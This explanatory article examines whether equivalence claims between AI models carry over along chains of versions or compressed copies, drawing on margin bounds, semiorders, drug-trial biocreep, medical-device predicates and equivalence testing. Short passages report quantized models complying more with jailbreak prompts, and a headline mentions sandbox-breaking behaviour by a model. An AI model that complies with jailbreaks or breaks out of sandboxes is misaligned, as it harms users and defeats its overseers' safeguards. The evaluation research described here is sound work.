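# Transitivity of model equivalence claims across AI evaluation suites

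## What it means to call two AI models equal

A model equivalence claim states that two AI models are equal in some respect, usually because they did about as well on the same test. Developers make such claims when they release a compressed copy of a model or replace an old version with a new one. Often nobody compares the newest model with the oldest. Readers see model A rated equal to model B in one evaluation and B rated equal to C in a later one, and they conclude that A and C are equal too. This conclusion assumes that the relation is transitive, meaning that if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Only some kinds of equality are transitive, so the conclusions readers can draw from a series of comparisons depend on what "equal" meant in each.

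### Tests, scores and versions

Most of these claims concern large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for people who test these models. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks, and a test item as a single question or problem in it. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of items together with the prompts, tools and scoring rules used to run them. The definition includes scoring rules because changing them alone can change a result. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) kept one model's output fixed and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer. Measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 23.2% to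 56.6%.

The usual score is the share of items a model gets right. In its *New Report*, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes two things this score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on exactly these items, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so two testers with the same data can disagree about whether the models are equal without either being wrong.

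*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines a version update as the replacement of an old model with a newer one, usually from the same family. A lineage is a series of models in which each derives from or succeeds an earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol form a lineage. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave all three the same 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. Mean accuracy was 63.4% for GPT-5.4, 65.7% for GPT-5.5 and 67.1% for Sol. Each comparison between neighbours is a link, and the two links make a chain from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Xu and Wu also compared GPT-5.4 with Sol directly; a chain is normally used instead of that comparison.

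### Equality as a relation

In mathematics, an equivalence relation is one that is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if A is related to B, then B is related to A) and transitive (if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C). Having the same birthday is an equivalence relation. It sorts people into groups that never overlap, and everyone within a group is interchangeable as far as birthdays go. Living within a mile of someone is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, because the first and last of three houses along a road can be nearly two miles apart even when each house is within a mile of the next.

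Safety claims often need less than full equivalence. A regulator who wants to know whether a new model is at least as safe as an old one doesn't need the reverse claim. The relation "at least as safe as" is transitive but not symmetric, and transitivity is enough to pass a conclusion down a lineage. If each model is at least as safe as the one before it, the last is at least as safe as the first.

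### Five claims behind one word

Published claims seldom specify which relation is meant. Singh audited 16 statements that a compressed model was as good as its original. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and none gave a numerical tolerance in advance. Such wording is compatible with at least five different claims.

| Claim | What has to be true | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Same total score | Both models get the same share of items right on one suite | Yes |
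| No detected difference | A statistical test fails to find a difference | No |
| Difference within a declared margin | The true difference is smaller than a limit that the tester declared beforehand | No |
| Same answers | Both models are right on the same items and wrong on the same items | Yes |
| Same safety decision | An assessor who applies the same criteria accepts both models or rejects both | Yes |

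The two claims marked "No" fail because differences too small to count in one comparison can add up over several. The claim about answers needs refinement because a model's answers can change between runs. NAAIMES warns that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. For such a model, "same answers" has to mean the same chance of answering each item correctly. Xu and Wu estimated those chances by asking every model every question 50 times.

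Failing to detect a difference between two models is much weaker evidence of equality than showing that any difference is within a stated margin, though people often treat the two as the same. With few enough items, no test can detect a difference, but a claim about a margin needs enough data to rule out every larger difference. Singh looked at 309 published comparisons between one vendor's compressed models and the originals. The data established equality within 2 percentage points in 53 of them, and a test detected a difference in 19. In 240, the data established neither equality within that margin nor a difference.

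None of the first three claims in the table guarantees the same answers or the same safety decision. In a larger collection of 1,707 comparisons, Singh found 145 in which the compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those the two got different items right. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested a compressed copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The copy stores each weight (a number learned in training) in 4 bits instead of 16. Its BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference text, changed by 0.00 points, but its rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 20.9 points.

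*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured how often three small chat models and their compressed copies went along with harmful requests. In one setting, Kaya forced the opening words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The 8-bit copies showed no detectable change in the overall rate of harmful replies, but the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. In another setting, the models answered jailbreak prompts, which are requests phrased to get around a refusal, without a forced opening. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed no detectable change on the jailbreak prompts, but with the opening words forced, its rate of harmful replies was 24.2%, compared with 18.0% for the original. An assessor who used only the jailbreak prompts would have had no reason to treat the copy differently from the original.

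Kaya had also declared a margin of 5 points. On the forced replies, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B was within that margin according to the automated judge, with an estimated change of zero, but the human labels were too imprecise to confirm this. Individual verdicts were less stable, and the 4-bit copies changed roughly twice as many of them as the 8-bit copies did. On the jailbreak prompts, the same Llama copy complied 34.8% of the time, against 45.0% for the original. A rule that required compliance below 40% would therefore reject the original and accept the copy. However, the copy also refused more harmless requests that only resembled jailbreaks, so its lower compliance is not purely a gain in safety.

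Two models with identical weights can still warrant different safety decisions, because such decisions also cover a model's safeguards and users, which a test of the bare model leaves out. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it described the model as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The next versions followed the same pattern, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 is broadly available and blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

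### Three models on 1,000 items

Suppose models A, B and C form a lineage and answer the same 1,000 items. A scores 80.0%, B 77.0% and C 74.0%.

A reader who sees only A and B will want to know how much of the gap could be luck in the choice of items. The simplest estimate NIST describes is the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items. It is about 1.3 or 1.4 points for each model, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 77.5 to 82.5 for A, 74.4 to 79.6 for B, and 71.3 to 76.7 for C. The intervals for A and B overlap, so the reader would probably report that the models are about equal. A second reader, who sees only B and C, finds another 3-point gap with overlapping intervals and reports the same thing. Together, the two reports make A appear equal to C, although their scores are 6 points apart and their intervals do not overlap. Many people judge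 scores by overlap, but it is a crude test that ignores the fact that the models answered identical items.

The first reader's "about equal" covers little of the table. The total scores differ by 30 items, and nobody declared a margin. The scores also barely constrain churn, the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Churn could be anywhere from 3%, if B fails on 30 of the items that A got right and matches A on the rest, to 43%, if B solves all 200 items that A missed and fails on 230 that A solved. If the items test safe behaviour and the decision depends on a 75% pass mark, A and B pass but C fails, even though the second reader called B and C equal.

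### Why people chain comparisons

When all three scores are available, nobody needs a chain, because anyone can subtract C's score from A's. Chains become tempting when the suite has changed since A was tested, or when A is no longer available. If the old models can still be run, a direct comparison means testing them again, which is expensive. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of translating advanced mathematics into a proof-checking language, running nine models on 341 tasks each cost $125,606, or about $14,000 a model. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over one programming benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it lists, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. Long open-ended tasks cost even more. An Anthropic experiment in which AI built a C compiler cost about $20,000, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).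 *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking rose even as the price of running a model of given ability fell.

Full safety evaluations also take staff time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most combinations of risk and method. New models arrive too quickly for a developer to comfortably repeat that work against every predecessor. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of models and their retirement dates, shows eight models in the Claude Opus line alone, from Opus 4, whose identifier is dated May 2025, to Opus 5.5, in service by late 2026.

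The same list shows that Opus 4 went out of service in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and that Opus 4.5 will follow in January 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to the model fail. It has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights, but outsiders cannot run them. Outsiders who want to compare Opus 5.5 with Opus 4 now have to use old results, and if the two models were never tested on the same suite, those results allow only an indirect comparison through the versions in between.

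Chained claims turn up mainly in three places. The first is compression. Kaya points out that the chat models that run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the evaluated model. Anyone who relies on the original's results assumes that the copy is equal to it. The second is the version upgrade, which *Beyond the Mean* (2026) calls the most routine evaluation in language-model development. Customers eventually have to upgrade when the vendor withdraws the old model. The third is safety assessment, where the European Commission's chapter excuses a developer from independent external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as a safe reference.

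## How small differences add up along a chain

### From exact equality to equality within a margin

Having the same score on a fixed suite is transitive. If models A and B have the same score, and B and C do too, then A and C must have the same score. The same is true of any label that a tester attaches to each model separately, such as a list of right and wrong answers or a verdict of "pass" or "fail". The suite has to stay fixed so that B has the same score in both comparisons.

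The proof no longer works if equality allows a margin. Suppose a tester counts two models as equal if their scores differ by no more than 3 percentage points. In the example of three models on 1,000 items, A scored 80.0%, B 77.0% and C 74.0%. Under this rule, A equals B and B equals C, but A and C are 6 points apart. The same thing happens with real models. Of the three GPT models that Xu and Wu tested, GPT-5.5 scored 2.3 points above GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.4 points above GPT-5.5. Both differences are within the 3-point margin, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7 points above GPT-5.4.

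The triangle inequality limits how far apart the ends of a chain can be. For any three numbers,

|a − c| ≤ |a − b| + |b − c|

If neither difference on the right exceeds the margin m, the difference on the left can't exceed 2m. Each additional model adds a term of at most m, so the two ends of a chain of k links differ by at most k × m. Some chains reach this bound, so it can't be tightened without knowing more about the links. For example, A and C differ by 6 points, the most that two links with a 3-point margin allow.

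The bound also holds in one direction, which is enough for most safety claims. If each new model scores no more than m below the one before it, the last scores no more than k × m below the first. A tester can use this to work out how many links a chain can have while still supporting a conclusion. A scored 5 points above the pass mark of 75%. B can score at most 3 points below A, so B must pass. C can score up to 6 points below A, so the chain doesn't establish that C passes, and in fact C fails. If the first model had scored 90%, every model in a chain of five links would pass.

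A tester could also fix the total margin first and divide it among the links. To keep the ends of a ten-link chain within 3 points, each link gets a margin of 0.3 points. But the tester must know the length of the chain in advance, and the developer of a continuing lineage doesn't know it. Margins that halve each time (1.5 points, then 0.75, and so on) never add up to more than 3, however long the chain becomes. However, the fifth margin is below 0.1 points, which is less than one item on a 1,000-item suite. Sampling error, which the bound leaves out, would be much larger than a margin that small.

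### Drift and cancellation

The bound describes the worst case, in which every link moves the score in the same direction by the full margin. Differences in opposite directions offset each other, so a chain that goes from 80% to 77% and back to 80% ends with no difference. If each link is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 3 points, independently of the others, the typical difference between the ends grows with the square root of the number of links. For ten links it is about 9.5 points, which is well below the worst case of 30 but still more than three times the margin.

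A small, steady drift in scores eventually exceeds the random variation, because random differences partly cancel out. Suppose each new model loses 1 point on average, with random variation of about 3 points in either direction. The loss is hard to see in any one link. Over nine links it adds up to 9 points, which equals the typical size of the accumulated random variation (3 × √9), and over longer chains the drift is larger.

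Whether a lineage drifts depends on why its models change. Quality falls each time a developer compresses a model to save memory, or deliberately gives up nearly 3 points within the margin at every release to make the model cheaper. New flagship models tend to drift upwards in capability, which is compatible with a claim that the newest model is at least as useful as the oldest but undermines a claim that it is no more dangerous. Readers can't tell whether the differences accumulate or cancel out if testers report only that each was within the margin. They can add the differences up if testers publish each one with its sign and all of them come from the same suite.

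### Semiorders and heaps

Psychologists and economists met the same problem in human preferences long before anyone compared language models. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1956) imagined 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube's worth of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. A drinker who prefers one cube to five can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups. The drinker is therefore indifferent between the cups in each of the 400 neighbouring pairs but still prefers the first cup to the last.

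Luce proposed a structure called a semiorder to describe such judgements. In its simplest form, every item has a value, and one item counts as clearly better than another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Otherwise the two are indistinguishable. With the margin m as the threshold, model scores form a semiorder, and some inferences remain valid in it:

- "Clearly better" is transitive. If A beats B by more than m and B beats C by more than m, then A beats C by more than 2m.
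- If A is clearly better than B, and B is indistinguishable from C, then A scores higher than C, though perhaps by only a little. The second link can take back at most m, and the first gained more than m.
- A third model can separate two that look equal. If A is clearly better than D but B is not, then A scores higher than B, even if A and B are within the margin of each other.

So a chain still gives information about the order of the models if it contains clear wins, but if every link is "about equal", it gives only the k × m bound.

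The sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, is older than Luce's coffee example and makes a stronger assumption. A large pile of sand is a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't one. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Luce's example involves no contradiction because it doesn't assume that a judgement about one cup must also hold for the next. The sorites does assume this, and so does anyone who reasons that model B must be safe because it barely differs from model A, which is safe. Applied along a long enough chain, the rule "a difference of 3 points never turns a safe model into an unsafe one" would make every model safe, so it must fail at some link. Philosophers still disagree about whether a word like "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody knows or no sharp boundary at all.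 An assessor can avoid the dispute by setting a pass mark, but then has to accept that two nearly identical models may fall on different sides of it.

### Sorting scores into bands

Transitivity returns if the assessor sorts scores into bands and counts two models as equal when they share a band. Each model's band depends only on its own score, so the proof for exact equality applies again. With bands ten points wide, B at 77% and C at 74% both fall in the band from 70% up to 80%, while A, at exactly 80%, falls in the next one. B is three points from both A and C but counts as equal only to C. Bands also allow larger differences between "equal" models than the margin did, since models at 70.0% and 79.9% share a band.

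Moving the boundaries between bands only changes which models with close scores are separated. On a suite of 1,000 items, the smallest possible difference is one item, or 0.1 points. If models one item apart always shared a band, then 0 correct would share a band with 1, 1 with 2, and so on up to 1,000, leaving only one band. Any scheme with at least two bands must therefore separate some pair of scores that differ by one item. An assessor has to choose between a tolerance that treats all small differences alike and a classification in which, if A is equivalent to B and B to C, A is also equivalent to C.

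### Where tolerance and chaining coexist

Cryptographers routinely use the hybrid argument to chain approximate equalities, sometimes over enormous numbers of links, and their conclusions hold. To prove that an encryption system is as good as an ideal one, a cryptographer constructs a series of hybrids that runs from the real system to the ideal one, with one small change at each step. The cryptographer then shows that no efficient test can tell two neighbours apart with an advantage greater than a tiny ε, where the advantage is the difference between the probabilities that the test outputs "yes" on one system and on the other. By the triangle inequality, any single efficient test has an advantage of at most k × ε between the two ends of a k-link series.

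This is the same bound as in the model chain, but here it is useful because ε is so small. Cryptographers require ε to be negligible, which means that as the security parameter (roughly, the key length) grows, ε eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in that parameter. The total therefore stays negligible even if the number of hybrids grows as a polynomial, provided that one negligible bound covers all the links. For example, about a million links (2 to the power 20), each with an advantage of at most 2 to the power −128, give a total of at most 2 to the power −108. By contrast, a 3-point margin gives a bound of 102 points after 34 links, which rules out nothing because scores can't differ by more than 100 points.

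The hybrid argument also requires the same class of tests at every link. Each link covers all efficient tests, so any efficient test used to compare the two ends would fail to separate each pair of neighbours. If one link covered one set of tests and the next link another, the conclusion would hold only for tests in both sets. An evaluation suite is a single test, or at most a small collection, so agreement on it is little evidence of agreement on a test that nobody ran.

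A developer can also compare two models' probabilities of producing each possible reply to a prompt. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If this distance is 0.01 for two models on some prompt, the frequency of any feature of the reply, such as a refusal or a correct answer, differs by at most 1 percentage point. The distance obeys the triangle inequality because the inequality holds for each event separately, so bounds on the distance add along a chain as score margins do.

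Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of the gap between two models' output probabilities, does not obey the triangle inequality. The divergence from P to Q is the average, over replies drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. Suppose three successive models comply with a request 50%, 25% and 10% of the time. Using natural logarithms and looking only at whether they comply, the divergence is 0.14 from the first model to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third. From the first to the third it is 0.51, more than twice the sum. The total variation distances for the same two steps are 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to exactly the 0.40 between the first model and the third. Developers who have only KL figures can still bound the distance across the chain by converting each figure to a limit on total variation distance and adding the limits. By Pinsker's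 inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In this example the limits for the two steps add up to 0.48, compared with the true distance of 0.40.

### Fixed and moving references

A tester can keep margins from adding up by comparing every new model with A. Each accepted model is then within m of A, and any two are within 2m of each other, however many models the tester accepts. With a 3-point margin, the tester accepts B and rejects C, but would also accept C if B replaced A as the reference after being accepted.

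A fixed reference has drawbacks. Someone must be able to run it for years, or at least rely on old results from an unchanged suite, and Anthropic's retirement of Claude Opus 4 shows how soon outsiders can lose the ability to run a model. A fixed reference also fails to protect improvements. If B had scored 90% and C 77%, C would pass against A even though users switching from B would get a model that scores 13 points lower. A moving reference would catch that drop because it compares C with B.

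A third rule keeps the advantages of both by replacing the reference only when a new model scores higher. The reference score can then never fall, so every accepted model scores at least a − m, and the drop from 90% to 77% still leads to rejection. But a lucky measurement can make a worse model look better. Anyone writing rules for comparing models with their predecessors, as the EU has done for its safe reference models, has to choose among such options. Drug and device regulators have faced the same choice for decades, with much longer chains.

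### Biocreep in drug trials

When an effective drug already exists, giving some patients a placebo can be unethical, so researchers often test a new drug against the existing one. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that the new drug is worse by no more than a set margin. If that drug then becomes the comparator for the next trial, effectiveness may erode from one generation to the next, which is called biocreep. The US Government Accountability Office's *New Drug Approval* (2010) describes the end point of biocreep as the approval of drugs no better than a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration was already advising companies on how to avoid it in 1992.

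*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of trials to find out when biocreep occurs. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial of a drug, in which patients on placebo suffered the illness or death under study at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each of a new drug with a randomly drawn true effect. The simulation ran 1,000 chains for every combination of assumptions. An approved drug counted as ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.10 times the drug's rate, and as harmful if the placebo rate was lower than the drug's.

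To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. A relative margin like this shrinks with the standard's effect, so a drug with no effect can never pass if the standard itself works, though a nearly useless one can. Losing half the effect at each link, on the logarithmic scale that Everson-Stewart and Emerson used, would reduce the ratio from 1.5 to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05.

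The table gives the highest rates, as a share of sequences, from Everson-Stewart and Emerson's first two sets of simulations. In both sets, the average quality of new drugs stayed the same throughout a sequence.

| Condition | Approved an ineffective drug | Approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random between trials | 13.3% | 3.1% |
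| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |

The rates in the first row come from the most pessimistic assumption about new drugs. When new drugs were on average as good as the original or only slightly worse, no more than 0.6% of sequences approved an ineffective one. Everson-Stewart and Emerson concluded that biocreep was rare unless a drug's effect changed from trial to trial, which violates the constancy assumption. Larger trials helped much less when effects changed. With five times as many observed events, the highest rate for ineffective drugs in these simulations fell from 6.0% to 1.0% when effects were constant, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when the share of patients who could benefit was shrinking.

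Everson-Stewart and Emerson found even higher rates in later simulations with a shrinking share. In one setting, the proportion of sequences in which an ineffective drug was approved rose from zero to 23% when new drugs were on average slightly worse than the current standard rather than slightly worse than the original drug. When the analysis ignored uncertainty about the standard drug's effect, the highest rates were 48% for ineffective drugs and 36% for harmful ones.

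In one group of sequences with a shrinking share, the first ineffective drug was typically approved late, in the ninth trial. Sequences with such approvals had changed standards more often than those without (5.7 times on average, compared with 3.2) and had overestimated the first drug's effect by more. The analysis estimated a new drug's effect against placebo by adding its difference from the standard to the standard's estimated effect, so an inflated result at the start made every later drug look better.

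These reassuring results about drug trials don't apply to every chain of model comparisons. In the main simulations, a new drug replaced the standard only if its estimated effect was larger, so the reference was not free to move down at every link. The analysis also carried an estimate of each drug's effect against placebo along the chain. A tester who checks only that each model is within 3 points of the previous one has neither protection. The constancy assumption has a close parallel in AI evaluation, since the reference model's score can change when testers alter the prompts or scoring rules between comparisons.

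Evidence from real trials mostly supports the view that creep is uncommon. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010), in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, combined 175 comparisons from 170 trials. The average relative risk was 0.994, where 1 means no difference and lower figures favour the new treatment. Among the 130 treatments that met the criteria for non-inferiority, it was 0.995. The margins were wide, with the median allowing a relative risk of 1.31, but on average the new treatments performed about as well as the standard ones. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, also found a positive average effect in registered trials. Both analyses measured single links, not whole chains, and Soonawala and colleagues warn that publication bias may have favoured new treatments.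 An average difference near zero is consistent with gains and losses cancelling out across medicine as a whole, but it doesn't rule out drift in one line of drugs.

In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) took the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated what would happen if 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the standard. For the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse. That figure depends on the assumed 69%, which nobody has observed. Still, the simulation shows that the margins themselves filtered out few inferior treatments, so the good average in real trials must be due in large part to the quality of the drugs that companies chose to test.

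GAO looked for biocreep in the 18 new drugs that the FDA had approved mainly on non-inferiority evidence, out of 175 applications submitted between 2002 and 2009. The most common margin was 10%. Some of the comparison drugs had themselves been approved through trials against another drug, which is how a chain begins. Karst (2010), in the headline of *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies*, summarised the outcome as no evidence of biocreep. But GAO notes that nobody can determine whether biocreep has occurred without a placebo group. FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep using the old comparator unless the new drug proved superior to it. Under this rule the reference can only improve, which may explain the lack of creep better than the margins do.

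Trial designers have proposed other ways to anchor a chain. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled results. When a treatment is shortened step by step, each accepted duration can become the comparator for the next. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all the durations in a single trial instead. A developer who compresses a model in several stages could likewise test every compressed copy alongside the original.

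Long chains are more likely with software because it is quick and cheap to update. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated automatic approval of successive updates to medical algorithms. Biocreep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approvals, occurred regularly under simple policies that did not control the rate of wrong approvals. Two policies that did control it limited biocreep and still approved most beneficial updates.

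### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Most medical devices that the FDA reviews before sale in the US reach the market through a longer-running chain of equivalence claims. Under section 510(k) of federal food and drug law, a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. Congress set up the system in 1976, and at first the predicate had to date from before that year. A 1990 law allowed manufacturers to use later devices as well, including ones that had themselves been cleared this way, so the reference, in the terms used for models, was no longer fixed.

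The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA, found that many of the original predicates in these chains were on sale before 1976, and that the FDA had sorted them into risk classes by type without assessing the safety of individual devices. A finding of substantial equivalence means only that a new device is as safe and effective as its predicate. Because "at least as safe as" is a transitive relation, a chain of correct findings would show that the newest device is at least as safe as the first, but it would not show that either is safe. The committee concluded that the process could not become a real evaluation of safety while it relied on equivalence to any earlier device, and recommended replacing it. It did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and said that long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them.

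A chain can also pass on defects. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (JAMA, 2023) examined 156 devices that came through the 510(k) route and had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for products with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched controls (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

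The association is strong, but it doesn't prove that particular faults passed from one device to the next, since some kinds of device may be riskier in every generation. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported on a companion study in which new products that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled, so a predicate's age doesn't appear to be a problem in itself. Products whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled.

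The FDA kept the 510(k) route and has revised it in stages since 2011. In 2018 it considered drawing public attention to devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. After public comments it dropped the focus on age, partly because an older implant may have a long record of safe use. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft issued eight months after the JAMA study, recommends choosing a predicate by its record. The predicate should have been tested with well-established methods, perform at least as well as expected, and have no unresolved safety problems from its design or use and no design-related recalls. These recommendations are not binding and leave the legal test of substantial equivalence unchanged. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in March 2026.

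## How finely a test can tell two models apart

The k × m bound applies to the true differences between models, but a tester has only estimates of them. An evaluation's resolution is the smallest true difference that it can reliably detect or rule out. When the resolution is coarse, a tester can report "no difference" between each model in a chain and the next, even if the first and last models differ greatly. The tester can also be unable to show that two nearly identical models are close.

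### Differences that nobody detected

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two models are equally accurate. The tester divides the observed gap in accuracy by its standard error, the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce, to get z. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as a detected difference, because equally accurate models produce a value that extreme only 5% of the time.

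Models A, B and C scored 80.0%, 77.0% and 74.0% on 1,000 items. If a tester treats the three sets of results as independent samples, the standard error of each gap is roughly 1.9 points, so z is about 1.6 for A against B, 1.6 for B against C and 3.2 for A against C. The tester finds no difference between A and B or between B and C, but finds a clear difference between A and C.

"No detected difference" is not transitive because every such test has a built-in tolerance. Here, any gap below about 3.7 points goes undetected, as if someone had declared a margin of that size. Nobody chose this tolerance, and it grows as the number of items falls, so models tested on fewer items are more likely to pass as equal. With 250 items instead of 1,000, it doubles to about 7.4 points, and even A and C would pass as equal.

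*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a count from the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in which about 38% of articles with non-significant results treated them as showing no effect.

Treating the samples as independent also wastes information. All three models answered the same items, and an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a paired standard error, which takes this into account:

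SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The more the two models' item scores correlate, the smaller the error. When every item is simply right or wrong, a tester can use McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the models disagree. Suppose A scores 80% and B scores 77%. If churn between them is 12%, with 75 items that only A got right and 45 that only B got right, then z is 30 divided by √120, or 2.7, and the tester detects the difference. If churn is 30%, with 165 items that only A got right and 135 that only B got right, then z is 30 divided by √300, or 1.7, and the tester doesn't. Comparing the models item by item can make considerably smaller differences detectable, but some will still be too small to detect.

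### Reversing the burden of proof

To support a claim of equality, a tester has to start from the opposite assumption. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, abbreviated to TOST. According to Lakens, equivalence testing comes from pharmacokinetics, where researchers sometimes want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It has four steps:

1. Before running anything, declare the margin m.
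2. Assume that the new model is worse than the old one by m or more, and test whether the data contradict this at the 5% level.
3. Assume that the new model is better by m or more, and test that in the same way.
4. Declare the models equivalent only if the data contradict both assumptions.

If A and B have 12% churn, A's observed lead of 3.0 points has a paired standard error of 1.09. With a margin of 5 points, the observed lead is 1.8 standard errors below a true gap of 5 points in A's favour and 7.3 above a true gap of 5 points in B's favour. Both distances exceed the one-sided limit of 1.645, so the tester can reject both gaps and declare A and B equivalent within 5 points. The tester can reach the same verdict more quickly by checking that the 90% confidence interval, here 1.2 to 4.8 points, lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests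 leaves out 5% at its own end.

The data therefore show both that A and B differ and that they are equivalent within the margin. Lakens lists this as one of four possible outcomes. The other three are equivalence with no detected difference, a detected difference without demonstrated equivalence, and an undetermined result, where the data show neither.

Because of this reversal, a small sample makes equivalence harder to claim, whereas in an ordinary test it favours the claim that two models are equal. With 100 items and 12% churn, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the 90% interval extends 5.7 points either side of the estimate. Even two models with identical scores would therefore fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

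TOST makes each pairwise equivalence claim trustworthy, but it doesn't make equivalence transitive. If B and C also have 12% churn, they pass at a 5-point margin, as A and B did, but A and C fail.

A non-inferiority test, which is enough for many safety claims, simply drops the third step.

### What a margin costs in test items

The number of items a tester needs follows from the churn. On each item, the difference between two models' scores is +1, 0 or −1. If the models are equally accurate overall, these differences average zero and their variance equals the churn, so the standard error of the gap over n items is √(churn / n). To pass a one-sided test, the estimated gap has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin. Estimates vary, so Singh leaves room for another 0.842 standard errors, which an estimate stays within 80% of the time on any one side. Setting m equal to the sum,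 (1.645 + 0.842) × √(churn / n), and solving for n gives:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / m²

The median churn in Singh's collection of compressed models is 12%. At that churn and a margin of 2 points, a test needs 1,855 items. It would need 7,722 if the two models were treated as independent samples.

With 1,855 items, a non-inferiority test has an 80% chance of passing, but Singh presents this as the figure for equivalence. Equivalence requires two tests to succeed rather than one, and an estimate can stray too far in either direction, so the chance of passing with 1,855 items is only about 60%. Lakens's formula allows for this by replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the requirement to about 2,570 items.

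Both figures assume that the models are truly equal. If the new model is 1 point worse, a 2-point margin leaves only 1 point of room, and the number of items required rises to about 7,400. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items, because the margin is squared in the formula.

This makes long chains expensive to test. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that the first and last models in a chain of five links are within 2 points of each other. The k × m bound limits each link to a margin of 0.4 points, a fifth of the original. Each link then needs 25 times as many items, or about 46,400 for non-inferiority and 64,200 for equivalence. At AutoformBench's price of about $41 per task per model, 46,400 items would cost $1.9 million for each model tested.

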